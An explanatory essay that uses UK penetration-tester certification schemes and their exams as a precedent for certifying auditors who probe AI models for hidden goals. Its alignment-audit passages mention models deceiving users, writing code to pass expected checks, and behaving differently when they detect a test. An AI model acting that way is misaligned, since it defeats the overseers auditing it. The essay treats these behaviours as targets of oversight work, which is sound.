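# Penetration-tester certification as a precedent for adversarial AI auditing

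## What penetration testers and alignment auditors do, and what a certificate claims about them

Penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. *CHECK penetration testing*, a web page of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), adds to this definition that testers use the tools and techniques an adversary might. Companies and government departments buy these tests from specialist firms. For about two decades, bodies in the UK and elsewhere have certified testers and approved the firms that employ them.

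Alignment auditing is much younger than penetration testing. An alignment audit is an open-ended investigation of an AI model for hidden goals, deception or other harmful tendencies. The auditors, who may be people or AI agents, act adversarially by trying to bring out behaviour that ordinary use would not reveal. Like penetration testers, they search a complicated system for something that may not be there, and the client has to decide how far to trust the result. Penetration testing has long used certificates to try to establish that trust, which makes it a natural precedent for certifying auditors of AI models.

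### One penetration test, from scoping to report

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, within an agreed scope and time. A local council might, for example, buy a test of its internal network under CHECK, the scheme through which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approves firms to test government and critical-infrastructure systems.

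The work begins with a meeting. Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), the council sends the people who own the risk and technical staff who know where its network ends. The firm sends a CHECK Team Leader, the senior of the scheme's two grades of tester. They agree which system to test, what it consists of, which attackers worry the council (such as an outsider on the internet or a disgruntled clerk with a login) and which kinds of test to run. They also have to agree a realistic amount of time for the work. The council hands over its network diagrams if it has them.

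Somebody must then give permission, because without it the same acts would be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), interviewed 54 people who sell, buy or oversee security tests, nearly all of them in the UK. Most testing firms said they ask the client to sign a statement of its legal authority over the systems in scope and make no further checks. Testers often discover during the first reconnaissance that an outside company runs the client's mail server, and they have to wait for that company's consent.

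The testers start by identifying the machines on the network, their open ports (the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections), and the software that answers on them. They compare what they find with known weaknesses and look for careless configuration. For example, they might find a forgotten file server with a guessable password, log in, find an administrator's stored credentials there, and use these to open the payroll system. A guessable password on an unimportant server might rate as a medium risk on its own, but it is a serious risk here because it leads to payroll. Each captured machine may give access to another network, where the testers repeat the process if the scope allows it.

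Many real tests stop short of this. Some of the firms Knowles and colleagues interviewed did not exploit weaknesses by default, and one said most of its clients disliked exploitation. Another described clients who ruled out the attack, then gave the tester a login and asked them to continue as if it had worked.

At the end, the testers remove what they left behind, as far as they can, and write the report. NCSC wants a summary for non-technical readers, then a list of vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the testers confirm where possible that it exists, name the affected machines, rate the risk as high, medium, low or informational, and propose a fix.

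Two services related to penetration testing have similar names. A vulnerability scan uses an automatic tool to check machines for known weaknesses, perhaps with a person glancing over the output. A red-team exercise is a longer, less restricted attack, which may include deceptive emails to staff or physical entry to a building, and it tests how well the organisation copes with a persistent intruder. (AI companies use "red-teaming" more loosely, for almost any attempt to provoke bad output from a model.) The boundary between a scan and a penetration test is unclear. Knowles and colleagues ask how much manual review turns a scan into a test, or whether the real difference is exploiting the weaknesses found, and they found clients and firms frustrated by the ambiguity. Under NCSC's standard, testers may use scanners, but a firm fails if it relies on them heavily without explaining what the results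 mean for the particular customer.

### The same steps in an alignment audit

An audit of a language model can follow the same order. The developer and the auditors first agree on which model and version to audit and what access the auditors will have. An auditor who can only converse with the model sees roughly what a user sees. One who can also search the training data, or inspect the network's internal activity while it produces an answer, has something like the council's network diagrams. The parties also need to settle what would count as a finding. This is harder than it was for the council, because people may disagree about whether a model has a hidden goal, while everyone can agree on whether an intruder reached the payroll system.

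Next, in the exploration stage, the auditor talks to the model about many subjects, notes answers that are oddly flattering or evasive, and searches the training data for anything that could have rewarded such habits. The auditor then forms a hypothesis, for example that the model writes code to pass the checks it expects, whatever the user asked for. In the counterpart of exploitation, the auditor builds a situation in which the suspected tendency would show and runs it many times with altered wording to see whether the behaviour persists. The auditor then reports transcripts, the frequency of the behaviour, a proposed cause and their confidence in it.

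The parallel fails in two places. First, a tester who has opened the payroll system has proved that an attacker can open it, but an auditor with a transcript of the model deceiving a user has proved only that it happened once. The auditor needs further experiments to tell whether the cause was a stable goal, a prompt that invited play-acting, or chance. Second, a capable model may notice signs that a test is artificial and behave differently while it lasts, whereas a file server does not change its configuration because someone is scanning it.

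### Why neither job is easy to certify

An ordinary examination works because the examiner knows the answers, but nobody knows all the weaknesses in a live system. If the council's network contains N exploitable weaknesses and the testers report k of them, their coverage is k/N, but N is what the council hired them to find out. An examiner can instead use an artificial target full of known flaws. Researchers do much the same with AI models when they train in a planted objective, a hidden goal whose content they know. Whether success on artificial targets carries over to real ones is an empirical question.

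A rulebook also cannot supply the skill, which lies largely in choosing where to look. NCSC requires testers to cover all "obvious potential vulnerabilities" and to give priority to the areas of greatest risk, so testers must be able to recognise what is obvious and judge the risk. NCSC's *CHECK Service Provision Guidelines*, an older set of rules, base the objectivity and repeatability of results on the expertise and knowledge of the firm's staff. This is unusual, because in most kinds of testing repeatability is supposed to come from the procedure, so that it matters little who follows it.

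Penetration testers see their own work the same way. The firms that Knowles and colleagues interviewed each described using their own blend of several published methods. Interviewees strongly opposed any new standard for individual testers, partly because techniques change faster than a standards document could. In *This kind of pen tester doesn't test pens*, New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner says it is worth checking that a tester uses recognised guidance, but that this doesn't show the buyer how well the tester works.

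Then there is the clean report, which may mean a sound target or a weak tester. Some invented numbers show how much hangs on the difference. Suppose that half of all networks like the council's contain a serious flaw, that a strong tester finds such a flaw nine times in ten and a weak one three times in ten, and that neither raises false alarms. After a clean report from the strong tester, the chance that a flaw remains is

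0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

After a clean report from the weak tester it is

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

The two reports could be identical word for word. A council that thinks it is equally likely to have hired either tester should put the chance at about 29%. A certificate would let the council replace that estimate with one of the other two figures only if it reliably separated strong testers from weak ones.

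Later events only sometimes correct the error, because a breach a year after the test may have come through a hole that opened a month before the breach. The same calculation applies to alignment audits, but with worse inputs. Nobody has a good estimate of how many models have hidden goals, and figures for how often auditors find such goals come from experiments in which the goals were planted.

### Persons, firms and licences

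A certificate here means a body's statement that an individual has met a standard, usually by passing an examination. Accreditation is a scheme's statement that a firm has the staff, processes and conduct to do the work. (International standards use the word more narrowly, for the approval of bodies that themselves test or certify.) A licence is permission that the law requires before a person or firm may offer the service. Someone without a certificate can still trade, though customers may want one.

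When Knowles and colleagues did their interviews, many people in the British industry wanted an independent body for penetration testing, on the model of law or medicine, where a regulator can take away a doctor's licence. The supporters were mostly managers, while practising testers feared that such a body would end up policing anyone who did security research.

CHECK approves firms and also sets requirements for their staff. Under the older rules, a firm needed at least one Team Leader to have "Green Light" status, and dropped to "Red Light" if its last one left. The scheme also comes close to a licence for part of the market. In *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025*, Cradduck (2025), writing for a firm that sells CHECK tests, describes the scheme as mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data and optional for everyone else, so an unapproved firm may still sell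 tests to other customers.

According to NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024), CHECK approval covers the technical competence of the individual testers, the firm's adherence to NCSC's method, its commitment to improving its service and training its staff, and basic checks on its finances and security. The list includes nothing like a detection rate. NCSC also tells buyers that membership does not guarantee that using the firm will be free of security risk, and that it has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist industrial technology.

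### The bodies and their beginnings

CHECK is the older of the two main British schemes, but its starting date is hard to establish. CESG, then the information-security arm of GCHQ, ran it until October 2016, when NCSC replaced CESG. Knowles and colleagues described the scheme that year as more than a decade old. The older rules, reissued under NCSC's name, still list Windows NT among the main areas of expertise. Microsoft sold Windows NT in the 1990s, so the scheme probably dates from the end of that decade or shortly after. Its declared purpose was to make the testing that private firms already sold conform to government policy, so that departments could use it.

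CREST, originally the Council of Registered Ethical Security Testers, is a non-profit membership body that came out of the industry. It examines individual testers and accredits testing firms. In Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews*, its then president, Ian Glover, recalled a market "a bit like the Wild West", in which buyers did not know whom they were buying from or exactly what they were buying, and had no recourse when something went wrong. He also worried about testers who behaved improperly or accidentally brought down a client's system.

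The article dates CREST to late 2008, but Companies House's *Company Overview for CREST (GB) LTD (06024007)* records its incorporation on 11 December 2006. The official register is the better evidence, and its year matches the one in CREST's *About us*. UIA's *CREST International*, an entry in a directory of international organisations, dates the umbrella body CREST International to 2015. CREST had just under 200 member companies when Glover gave his interview, and CREST's *Our Vision* claims over 500 accredited members. That growth is good evidence that firms find membership worth paying for, but weak evidence about the quality of their tests, because firms would join for a badge that wins contracts either way.

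The Cyber Scheme trains and examines testers, and says that NCSC audits both its training and its examinations. The UK Cyber Security Council is the self-regulatory body for the country's cyber security profession, and awards professional titles at Practitioner, Principal and Chartered level. In November 2024 NCSC stopped naming approved examinations in its standard and began to require a Team Leader to hold at least the Council's Principal title, and a Team Member the Practitioner title. According to Cradduck, the requirement began in 2025 for leaders, and the deadline for members is March 2026. OffSec, an American company once called Offensive Security, issues the OSCP, a certificate that individuals earn by passing a timed practical hacking examination. The people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought it was increasingly popular with British recruiters and the main requirement among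 American ones.

### Four questions inside one

To ask whether certification works is to ask at least four things:

1. Does a certificate predict which testers find more?
2. Does it keep out the incompetent?
3. Does it secure good conduct?
4. Does it help buyers choose?

An examination for penetration testers might work like a driving test, which keeps some dangerous people off the road but gives little indication of which of those who pass will drive best. A gifted tester may also be careless with a client's data. An examination of hacking skill would not catch this, so it is a matter for codes of conduct and complaints procedures. Even an accurate certificate doesn't help a buyer choose between firms if every firm that bids has one. Knowles and colleagues found clients who could not tell providers apart even when some of the providers had CHECK or CREST approval. One client said it felt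 as though "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert".

Glover's complaints about the old market concerned conduct, recourse and the difficulty of buying, not whether certified testers find more flaws than uncertified ones. That question may matter most for alignment auditing, since the main danger is that an honest and well-mannered auditor misses a hidden goal. It is also the question with the least direct evidence. Knowles and colleagues reviewed the academic literature in 2016 and found no empirical study of how effective penetration testing is in practice.

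## What the examinations ask testers to do

A certificate can predict how well someone will test only if its examination requires the same abilities as the work. Two bodies, CREST and The Cyber Scheme, examine people for CHECK. According to The Cyber Scheme's *Becoming a CHECK Provider*, NCSC treats CREST's CRT and The Cyber Scheme's CSTM as equivalent for Team Members, and CREST's CCT and The Cyber Scheme's CSTL as equivalent for Team Leaders. OffSec's OSCP, which recruiters like, is designed differently from all four.

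### From multiple choice to a day-long attack

CREST's sequence starts with the Practitioner Security Analyst examination (CPSA), which has 120 multiple-choice questions on networks, operating systems and web technology and involves no hacking. One sample question asks how many addresses a "Class B" network contains (65,536). Wrong answers lose no marks, and the sample questions offer five options each. A candidate who knows half the answers and guesses blindly at the other sixty would score 60 + 12 = 72 marks on average, which is the pass mark.

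Candidates need a valid CPSA before they can sit the Registered Penetration Tester examination (CRT), which consists of practical tasks. CREST's *CRT FAQs* describes the CRT as NCSC's minimum standard for Team Members. People who want to lead CHECK tests take the harder Certified Tester examination (CCT), in either infrastructure or web applications. It has a practical and a written paper that includes a two-hour scenario on scoping, risk and report writing. A computer marks the practical, and CREST's assessors mark the scenario by hand.

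CREST redesigned the CCT in 2024. Candidates used to gather in hotels with their own laptops and tools, which an assessor had to check. CREST's *Sample CCT Application Scenario Paper* (2022) included a hands-on retest (a return visit to an earlier target) and told candidates to write at the standard of a client report. The whole practical day took six hours. Candidates now spend three hours on a machine that CREST provides, at one of more than 1,000 test centres, under an invigilator with no technical role. The scenario is now part of the written paper and has no hands-on element. CREST's *CCT APP FAQs* describes the new version as testing a wider set of skills.

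In The Cyber Scheme's Team Member examination (CSTM), an assessor or invigilator still watches in person as candidates attack a small network, and may award marks for a valid technique on the spot. A short interview follows. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTM (Cyber Scheme Team Member)* explains that someone who runs a suitable tool and can say why may earn more marks than someone who copied the command from a cheat sheet. An earlier version of the examination, described in The Cyber Scheme's *Joining Instructions*, also had an hour of multiple-choice questions and an hour of longer written answers, both since dropped.

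The Team Leader examination (CSTL) is even closer to a real job. The assessor plays the client, and the candidate has up to ten minutes to ask about scope before the test begins. At the end, the candidate draws a diagram of the network on a whiteboard and tells the client what they found.

OffSec's examination gives each candidate 23 hours and 45 minutes, including sleep, to attack a private network of six vulnerable machines. Three stand alone and are worth 20 points each, 10 for getting in and 10 for gaining an administrator's control. The other three form a Windows network worth 40 points, where the candidate starts with a working username and password, as if a breach had already happened. Candidates then have another day to write a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack. They get no points for a machine if they leave out its required screenshot.

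The bodies also differ on whether candidates may use automated tools. OffSec bans mass vulnerability scanners, tools that exploit weaknesses automatically, and AI chatbots. CREST installs a licensed copy of Nessus, a widely used scanner, on the CRT machine, and says both CRT and CCT show that a candidate can run scans and interpret the results. That is a modest claim for CCT, the examination for team leaders, given NCSC's rule against relying heavily on unexplained scanner output.

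The table gives the current terms of each examination.

| Examination | Format and length | Pass mark | Listed price | Valid for | Practical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREST CPSA | 120 multiple-choice questions, closed book; 2 h | 60% | None listed | 3 years | None |
| CREST CRT | Practical tasks; 2.5 h | 60% in infrastructure and 60% in web applications | None listed | 3 years | All |
| CREST CCT INF (infrastructure) | Multiple choice 1 h, written scenario 2 h, practical 3 h | Two-thirds in each of the three | None listed | 3 years | Half of marks and time |
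| CREST CCT APP (web applications) | As CCT INF | None stated in the FAQs | None listed | 3 years | Half of time |
| The Cyber Scheme CSTM | Practical with short report 2.5 h, preparation 15 min, interview 15 min | 60% on an item to pass it; 6 of 7 practical items, 2 of 3 report items, 5 of 6 interview items | £600 + VAT | 3 years for CHECK | 2.5 of 3 h, including the report |
| The Cyber Scheme CSTL-INF | Scoping questions up to 10 min, practical 4.5 h, interview | All of six listed abilities; no percentage | £1,600 + VAT | 3 years for CHECK | Most of the time |
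| The Cyber Scheme CSTL-APP | Scoping 15 min, practical 4 h, debrief 30 min | All of the listed abilities; no percentage | None listed | 3 years for CHECK | 4 of 4.75 h |
| OffSec OSCP+ | Attack on six machines 23 h 45 min, then 24 h to submit a report | 70 of 100 points | $1,699 for two attempts | OSCP+ 3 years, OSCP for life | All |

CREST candidates book and pay through Pearson VUE, which runs the test centres. The Cyber Scheme charges full price for a retake, and candidates must repeat the whole examination. OffSec sells a training course with one examination attempt for $1,749, only $50 more than the examination alone.

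Candidates can pass without succeeding in every part of an examination, so two people with the same certificate may have shown rather different skills. A CSTM candidate can pass despite failing any one of the seven practical items, including the one on Linux machines, and any one of the six interview items, including "Laws, Ethics, Scope and Risk". In the CCT INF practical, full marks on the four smaller sections come to 120 of 180, exactly two-thirds, so a candidate could in principle pass without attempting the largest section. OffSec lists a passing combination in which the candidate takes over all three separate machines but only the first of the three in the Windows network. In another, the candidate takes over the whole Windows network but gains only ordinary user access on the separate machines.

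### From an examination to a professional title

NCSC's switch from approved examinations to the UK Cyber Security Council's titles took effect in two stages. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives the deadlines as 31 March 2025 for Team Leaders, who need the Principal or Chartered title, and 31 March 2026 for Team Members, who need only Practitioner. (One answer in the same FAQ lists Principal as the requirement for Team Members, which contradicts its key points.) The later deadline applied only to Team Members already on NCSC's register on 4 December 2024. Newcomers need the title before NCSC will accept them.

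The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* divides the assessment for a title into five parts. Part A is the technical examination, which applicants with a valid pass don't have to sit again. Parts B to E cover what The Cyber Scheme calls "soft skills" and CREST calls non-technical competences. Neither body's guidance on the change lists them. Applicants fill in a form and supply evidence, then either have an interview with a peer or provide a written attestation from someone independent. The interviewers mostly come from the industry and hold the relevant title. The process was taking about eight weeks.

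The title therefore adds a judgement by fellow professionals on matters that a practical examination barely covers. Awarding it doesn't involve watching the applicant test a client's system. It also doesn't qualify a leader in new technical subjects, so one who qualified through a web-application examination can't act as the primary leader on an infrastructure test without passing in that subject too.

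The title needs no renewal, but the technical pass does. According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, holders at every level must keep a valid technical certificate alongside the title, and the requirement to pass a recognised examination every three years still stands after a communication from the Council in June 2025. Holders must also complete 75 hours of professional development over three years, or about half an hour a week, under arrangements that the Council was still working out.

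CREST and The Cyber Scheme don't explain why they require re-examination, but two reasons seem likely. The 2024 revision of the CCT INF added macOS and expanded the material on cloud services, so someone who passed a few years earlier was tested on less. A second examination also shows whether the holder can still do the tasks, which a record of training hours doesn't. OffSec used similar reasoning when it introduced the OSCP+ in November 2024. The "+" lapses after three years unless the holder passes another qualifying examination or completes a programme of further study, and OffSec presents it as evidence that the holder's knowledge is recent. The plain OSCP never expires, so an employer who sees it on a CV can't tell how recently the holder was examined.

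### The CRT as a task

The CRT is a good examination to work through because CREST publishes sample questions with their marks and answers. Candidates use a test-centre computer that displays a desktop running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with attack tools already installed. They can't use their own laptops or the internet, but they may upload notes and files beforehand. They have 15 minutes to read the questions and then 150 minutes to earn up to 160 marks, or less than a minute per mark.

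CREST's sample questions start with easy tasks. For two marks, the candidate finds a machine named "jaguar" on the network and reports which group of Windows machines it belongs to (the answer is "bigcats"). For another two, they identify which name in a supplied list belongs to a real user on a machine called "monkey". For five marks, they are given a machine's address and must break in, open a file with "trophy" or "secret" in its name, and copy out the value inside.

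The ten-mark questions take several steps. In one, the candidate starts on a restricted Windows desktop and has to escape the restrictions to read a file. In another, the candidate has to reach a server on a separate network by going through a specified machine. In a third, the candidate has to get past the new login page on a fictitious company's web portal and copy the value shown behind it.

A computer compares the typed answers with the stored ones. To pass, a candidate needs 60 of the 100 infrastructure marks and 36 of the 60 web marks. The infrastructure marks are split into five equal groups, so full marks in three of them would be enough to meet the infrastructure requirement. Candidates don't write a report, and no examiner asks how they got in.

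These questions include much of what the council's testers had to discover on the way from the forgotten file server to the payroll system. A CRT question based on the same attack would include the server's address, the information that it was vulnerable and a description of the file to look for. The examiner has a list of the flaws in an artificial target, and these questions give the candidate that list too. A high mark therefore shows that someone can exploit weaknesses once they know where to look. They could find a much smaller share of the flaws in a target without a list.

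A buyer can probably learn more from a fail than from a pass. Someone who can't break into a machine they know is vulnerable, even with the right tools, is unlikely to do so unprompted in a client's network. But a tester who passes may still not think to look at a forgotten server.

OSCP candidates get less guidance. OffSec supplies machines and objectives, and candidates have to find the way in themselves. One way in is enough, and a second flaw on the same machine earns no points. NCSC expects testers to cover every obvious vulnerability, so moving on after compromising a machine, which works well in the exam, would leave a real report incomplete.

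### What real tests contain that examinations leave out

The bodies describe the realism of their examinations differently. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTL-APP Assessment* (2025) tells candidates that the body designed the examination with NCSC to replicate a real engagement "as closely as possible". CREST's *Top Tips* (2024), a guide to the CCT practical, concedes that the environment is artificial and that CREST has reduced the number and complexity of the problems.

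**Scoping.** CRT and OSCP candidates are given their scope. The CSTL is the only practical examination here in which candidates have to ask about it, and the assessor who answers knows the network. Real clients often don't know theirs, as in the case of the mail server that turned out to belong to another company. They also don't always have the system ready for testing. NCC Group, a large testing firm, published *The why behind web application penetration test prerequisites* because clients lose sight of what a tester needs before starting. CREST, by contrast, builds and verifies each candidate's laboratory before the examination begins.

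**Unfamiliar systems.** CREST publishes the syllabus and a copy of the examination machine, and says that candidates will look for *known* vulnerabilities. It warns in its guide to the CCT that there isn't enough time to learn a new technique on the day. In a client's network, testers regularly meet software they have never seen and have to learn how it works. Examiners could hardly avoid this gap between the examination and the job, because they need fixed answers to mark against and a published syllabus to be fair to candidates. The gap would be wider for alignment auditors, since each new model is to some extent an unfamiliar system.

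**Time and when to stop.** Real tests usually last longer than an examination, as CREST acknowledges. Its guide advises candidates to work at one mark a minute, to abandon a password attack after a few minutes and to avoid "rabbit holes". This is sensible advice when every problem has a short solution. On a real test, an attack that takes two days may still be the one that matters, and the tester has to decide whether to continue before knowing if it will succeed. CRT candidates never face that decision, because they know they have finished when they find the trophy.

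OffSec lets exam candidates restore machines to their original state up to 24 times, and resets that limit once on request. A tester who crashes a council's payroll system on a real job can't simply reset it. The Cyber Scheme's *CSTL-INF Assessment* (2026) covers the risks of locking out users and interrupting services, along with ways to reduce them, so an assessor can ask about them. It is easier to examine whether candidates can explain how to avoid damage than whether they will take care late on the fourth day of a job.

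Every sample question in the CRT has an answer and every machine in the OSCP has a way in, so a candidate who finds nothing knows they have failed. In real work, the claim that there was nothing to find is the hardest for a tester to justify, and the earlier calculation showed how much its value depends on who makes it. The Cyber Scheme comes closest to examining whether candidates can justify it. Its CSTL-INF syllabus asks them to identify false negatives (flaws that a test misses), and in the CSTL-APP debrief they may describe what they would have done with more time. Neither body's published format includes a secure target for which the candidate has to defend a report of no findings.

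Some of these omissions result from the need to mark fairly. A computer checking a submitted string gives the same mark in Leeds and Singapore, but it can't assess judgement. An assessor can do that fairly in a face-to-face interview, provided that another assessor would have given the same mark.

### The missing statistics

The pages and candidate guides in which CREST, The Cyber Scheme and OffSec describe these examinations include no pass rates, measures of agreement between examiners or studies of how certificate holders perform later. The bodies may hold such figures privately or have published them elsewhere.

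A pass rate would show roughly how selective an examination is, although it would need to account for retakes, which CREST allows seven days after a failed CPSA and eight weeks after a failed CRT. Agreement between examiners matters for the CSTM and CSTL interviews, the CCT scenario and the OSCP report, which all involve human judgement. The Cyber Scheme already has much of what it would need to measure this agreement, because it records CSTL-APP engagements for audit and logs what candidates do to the target. A second assessor could therefore mark a sample without seeing the first marks.

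The closest thing to follow-up is a claim in The Cyber Scheme's promotional leaflet, *Cyber Scheme Team Member* (2025), of a "100% employment record for successful candidates". The leaflet doesn't give the number of candidates, the period covered or how The Cyber Scheme traced them. The examination's intended candidates include professionals seeking CHECK status, many of whom presumably already have jobs. Even a well-documented figure would show only that employers want certificate holders, not whether the holders find more flaws than other testers.

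Other claims would be easy to check. CREST says the CCT indicates five to six or more years' experience, so it could report how people with two, five and ten years score. The equivalence between CRT and CSTM would be more convincing if some candidates had sat both and mostly got the same result. Results could differ because a computer marks one exam and an assessor interviews candidates in the other.

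Limited disclosure of scores makes independent study harder. CREST doesn't disclose the scores of people who pass the CPSA, and CRT candidates learn their score only for a component they failed. The Cyber Scheme reports only pass or fail for the CSTM, as OffSec does for the OSCP. CCT candidates, however, receive a score for each section of the practical. For the other examinations, a researcher could compare how many flaws certified and uncertified testers find, but could not find out whether high scorers find more than those who barely passed.

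## What firms must show, and how their work is checked

Examiners see a tester for a few hours on a target the examiners built, while a body that approves firms can review their real work for as long as the approval lasts. Firms in the CHECK scheme send NCSC copies of most of the reports they write for clients, so NCSC is better placed than any examiner to learn how testers perform on live systems. How much it can learn depends on what the firms must do and record.

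NCSC sets out those duties in the Assured CHECK Scheme Standard. Version 1.1, dated November 2024, has sections on the firm, the testing method and the report. NCSC plans to review the standard every autumn and publish the result the following February.

### Who answers for a CHECK test

Every firm must name people to fill three roles. One is the Service Owner, who looks after the business side. According to NCSC, the Service Owner keeps the register of testers accurate, collects customer feedback, sends in an annual management report and makes sure client contracts let the firm pass reports on.

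The Technical Lead is responsible for the quality of the testing and the reports, approves testers' applications before NCSC sees them, and plans testers' training. NCSC expects a Technical Lead to be an experienced penetration tester but doesn't require it. The lead doesn't have to read every report, as long as the firm has a quality-control process and follows it. Each Team Leader must attend at least two NCSC masterclasses or events a year.

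Each test also has a Primary CHECK Team Leader, who is responsible for the team's "behaviours, actions and advice" and must be contactable by the client and the other testers throughout. NCSC's older *Service Provision Guidelines* required a Team Leader to be on site for as long as the testing lasted. The current Standard sets no limit on how many tests one leader may be responsible for at once.

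CHECK Team Leaders must be permanent employees. Team Members may be subcontractors, but they can't do CHECK work for two firms. Everyone needs SC clearance, a level of government vetting. The firm needs Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate of basic security, for the systems that hold client data. These rules protect the client from the tester, since a stolen report would list ways into the client's network, but they don't help anyone judge whether the tester will find those weaknesses.

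Buyers still have to make some checks themselves. NCSC doesn't sponsor every clearance, and tells buyers to confirm that a clearance is valid. It checks a firm's credit rating when the firm joins, and possibly again later, but a poor rating doesn't always keep a firm out.

### What the firm must do during a test

At the scoping meeting, a Team Leader must identify the testing that would give a full picture of the system's vulnerabilities. The firm also describes its tools so that the client knows they are safe and come from trusted sources.

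Clients sometimes ask for the wrong test. Suppose the council asks for a test of a new payroll system that its developers haven't finished. If the firm knows the test won't help the council understand its vulnerabilities, it must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the council insists, the firm may go ahead, but its report must record its advice and the council's decision. Anyone who later reads a clean report can then see why it means little. The clause depends on the firm recognising the problem and being willing to put its objection to a paying client in writing.

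The council might instead forbid any attack on the payroll system because an outage would delay salaries. The firm must then assess the system by other means, such as comparing the installed software versions with lists of known vulnerabilities. This comparison would reveal a missing security update, but not the administrator's password that testers found on a forgotten server in the earlier example.

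The firm must test for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the scope. Two annexes illustrate the phrase. For infrastructure, the minimum is to map the network, scan for open ports, identify the services behind them, assess their vulnerabilities, exploit them, and then do what a real attacker would do next, such as move to other machines. Web testers must also cover the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications, and repeat tests with different user roles. (Footnotes explain that NCSC based its definitions of most of these activities on the output of a language model from the company Perplexity.)

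The annexes mostly list activities, and a tester can do all of them and still miss a guessable password on a file server. Whether that password was "obvious" would then be a matter of opinion among testers.

Other clauses seem to require completeness. The firm must test each threat in the scope against each major component, try each mode of attack associated with a threat, and vary each attack, for example by trying a representative selection of weak passwords. A hypothetical test with three threats, twenty components and five modes of attack per threat would involve 300 combinations. Two testers working for a week have about 75 hours between them, which would leave 15 minutes for each combination and no time to follow up anything interesting.

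The older rules made these demands only where they were "reasonably practical". The current clauses drop that qualification. But NCSC still tells firms to prioritise the greatest risks and allows sampling that suits the system, so in effect the tester still decides what to leave out.

Firms could mistake other rules for NCSC's own. *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025) presents a minimum sample of ten per cent of a large estate as an NCSC requirement. The Standard does not contain this figure, which appears instead in the UK government's *IT Health Check (ITHC) supporting guidance*, where it applies to vulnerability scanning in organisations with many devices. A buyer can easily check that a firm scanned a tenth of the machines, but a scan of that size would probably miss a forgotten server.

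NCSC has relaxed its rule on damage. The older rules banned any test that might damage the system, such as running unchecked hacking scripts or generating excessive network traffic. Firms now must not cause damage deliberately and must use "all reasonable endeavours" to minimise accidents. They must also warn the client that no security test is free of risk and make sure the client has plans to keep operating if something breaks.

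After the test, the firm must tell the client to verify the clean-up. Once the client confirms that it has received the report, the firm must either erase the test data or move it to a secure store for as long as the law requires. Erasure is sensible because the data could help an attacker, but it also destroys the best record of what the testers tried.

### What goes into the report

Only a Team Leader who took part in the test may write the report, and the Primary Team Leader must sign it off. The report names both and states which machines were in and out of scope, the dates of testing, any sampling, any change to the boundaries and any restriction the client imposed.

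To rate a vulnerability, testers combine its score on a standard severity scale (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) with the harm it could do to the client and the protections already in place. They must explain any reduction in the rating. Their proposed fix must not favour one vendor's products, and it must come with an alternative in case the client can't fully carry it out in a reasonable time. The report must not contain passwords or personal data.

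Firms don't have to include in their reports failed attacks, the time they spent on each component or the raw output of their tools. A client can therefore learn from the report what the testers found and which areas they agreed to examine, but not how hard they looked in each one.

The table separates the parts of each requirement that an outsider could check from the parts that rest on judgement.

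| Requirement | What an outsider could check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, cleared team | Titles, clearances and employment records | Whether the team has the right mix of expertise |
| Primary Team Leader | Name in the report, discipline on the register | How closely the leader supervised the work |
| Scoping | Machines, dates and restrictions in the report | Whether the tests and the time allowed were adequate |
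| Recording an unsuitable request | The firm's advice and the client's decision in the report | Whether the request was unsuitable in the first place |
| Testing all obvious vulnerabilities | Only by repeating the test before the system changes | What counts as obvious |
| Limiting damage | Outages in the client's own records | Whether the precautions were reasonable |
| Clean-up | Leftover accounts and files on the system | How much the firm could have removed |
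| Interpreting scanner results | Unedited tool output in the report | How much explanation is enough |
| Ratings and fixes | A rating and a fix for every finding | Whether they suit this client |

The clause that matters most for coverage takes the most work to check, because to find out whether a firm overlooked an obvious flaw, someone else has to look for one. An outsider can confirm most of the other clauses from documents or from the client's own system.

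### What NCSC can see and do

A firm applying to join the scheme needs two recent test reports written by its proposed Team Leader under a company name, according to The Cyber Scheme. NCSC opens applications when it sees a need, and an invited firm has four weeks to apply. Membership is free, but the security certificate and the testers' titles cost money.

Two reports can show whether a leader writes clearly, confirms findings and rates them sensibly, but not what the leader missed, because NCSC doesn't see the client's network. Unless NCSC picks the reports itself, a firm will presumably send its best ones.

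Approved firms must submit every CHECK report on a system classified below SECRET through NCSC's portal. For systems at SECRET and above, the client keeps the report and NCSC may ask for it. NCSC assesses firms when they join and says it randomly samples their work throughout the year. Some clients have been uncomfortable about this, so NCSC assures them it uses the reports only for quality assurance and research into national trends.

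NCSC shares the results of its reviews only with the firm, so buyers can't tell approved firms whose reports are excellent from those whose reports regularly fall short. Neither the Standard nor the guide for buyers includes the number of reports NCSC reviews, the share that fail, or the number of firms and leaders it has removed. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether approval is hard to lose.

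Cradduck, whose employer sells CHECK tests, gives one of the few outside accounts of NCSC's supervision. He writes that NCSC now reviews reports more often and in greater number, that it found too many "tool output dumps", and that a Primary Team Leader whose reports don't meet the criteria could lose CHECK status. He offers no figures, and his employer has some reason to describe the supervision as strict. But the finding about output dumps is unflattering to his own industry, and it suggests that reviewers do catch one sort of poor work, scanner output that nobody has interpreted.

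Reviewing a single report can sometimes reveal a missed flaw. If an appendix lists an old version of a program with a well-known weakness, and the findings don't mention it, a reviewer can ask why. A reviewer can also question a report that covers 400 machines but has findings from only a dozen. But if the testers never found the password to the forgotten file server, their report would contain no such sign that they had missed it.

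An observer in the room would have a better chance of noticing. Under the older rules, NCSC audited firms by attending selected test sessions and reports were also read selectively. Firms were expected to give five working days' notice of each test where they could, and had to allow NCSC into their premises on reasonable notice. Newly approved firms typically received closer attention. The current Standard has no clause about attending tests, but firms are also bound by a separate agreement and a working-practices document, which may give NCSC further rights. Watching a test takes an expert several days, and testers may well be more thorough when observed.

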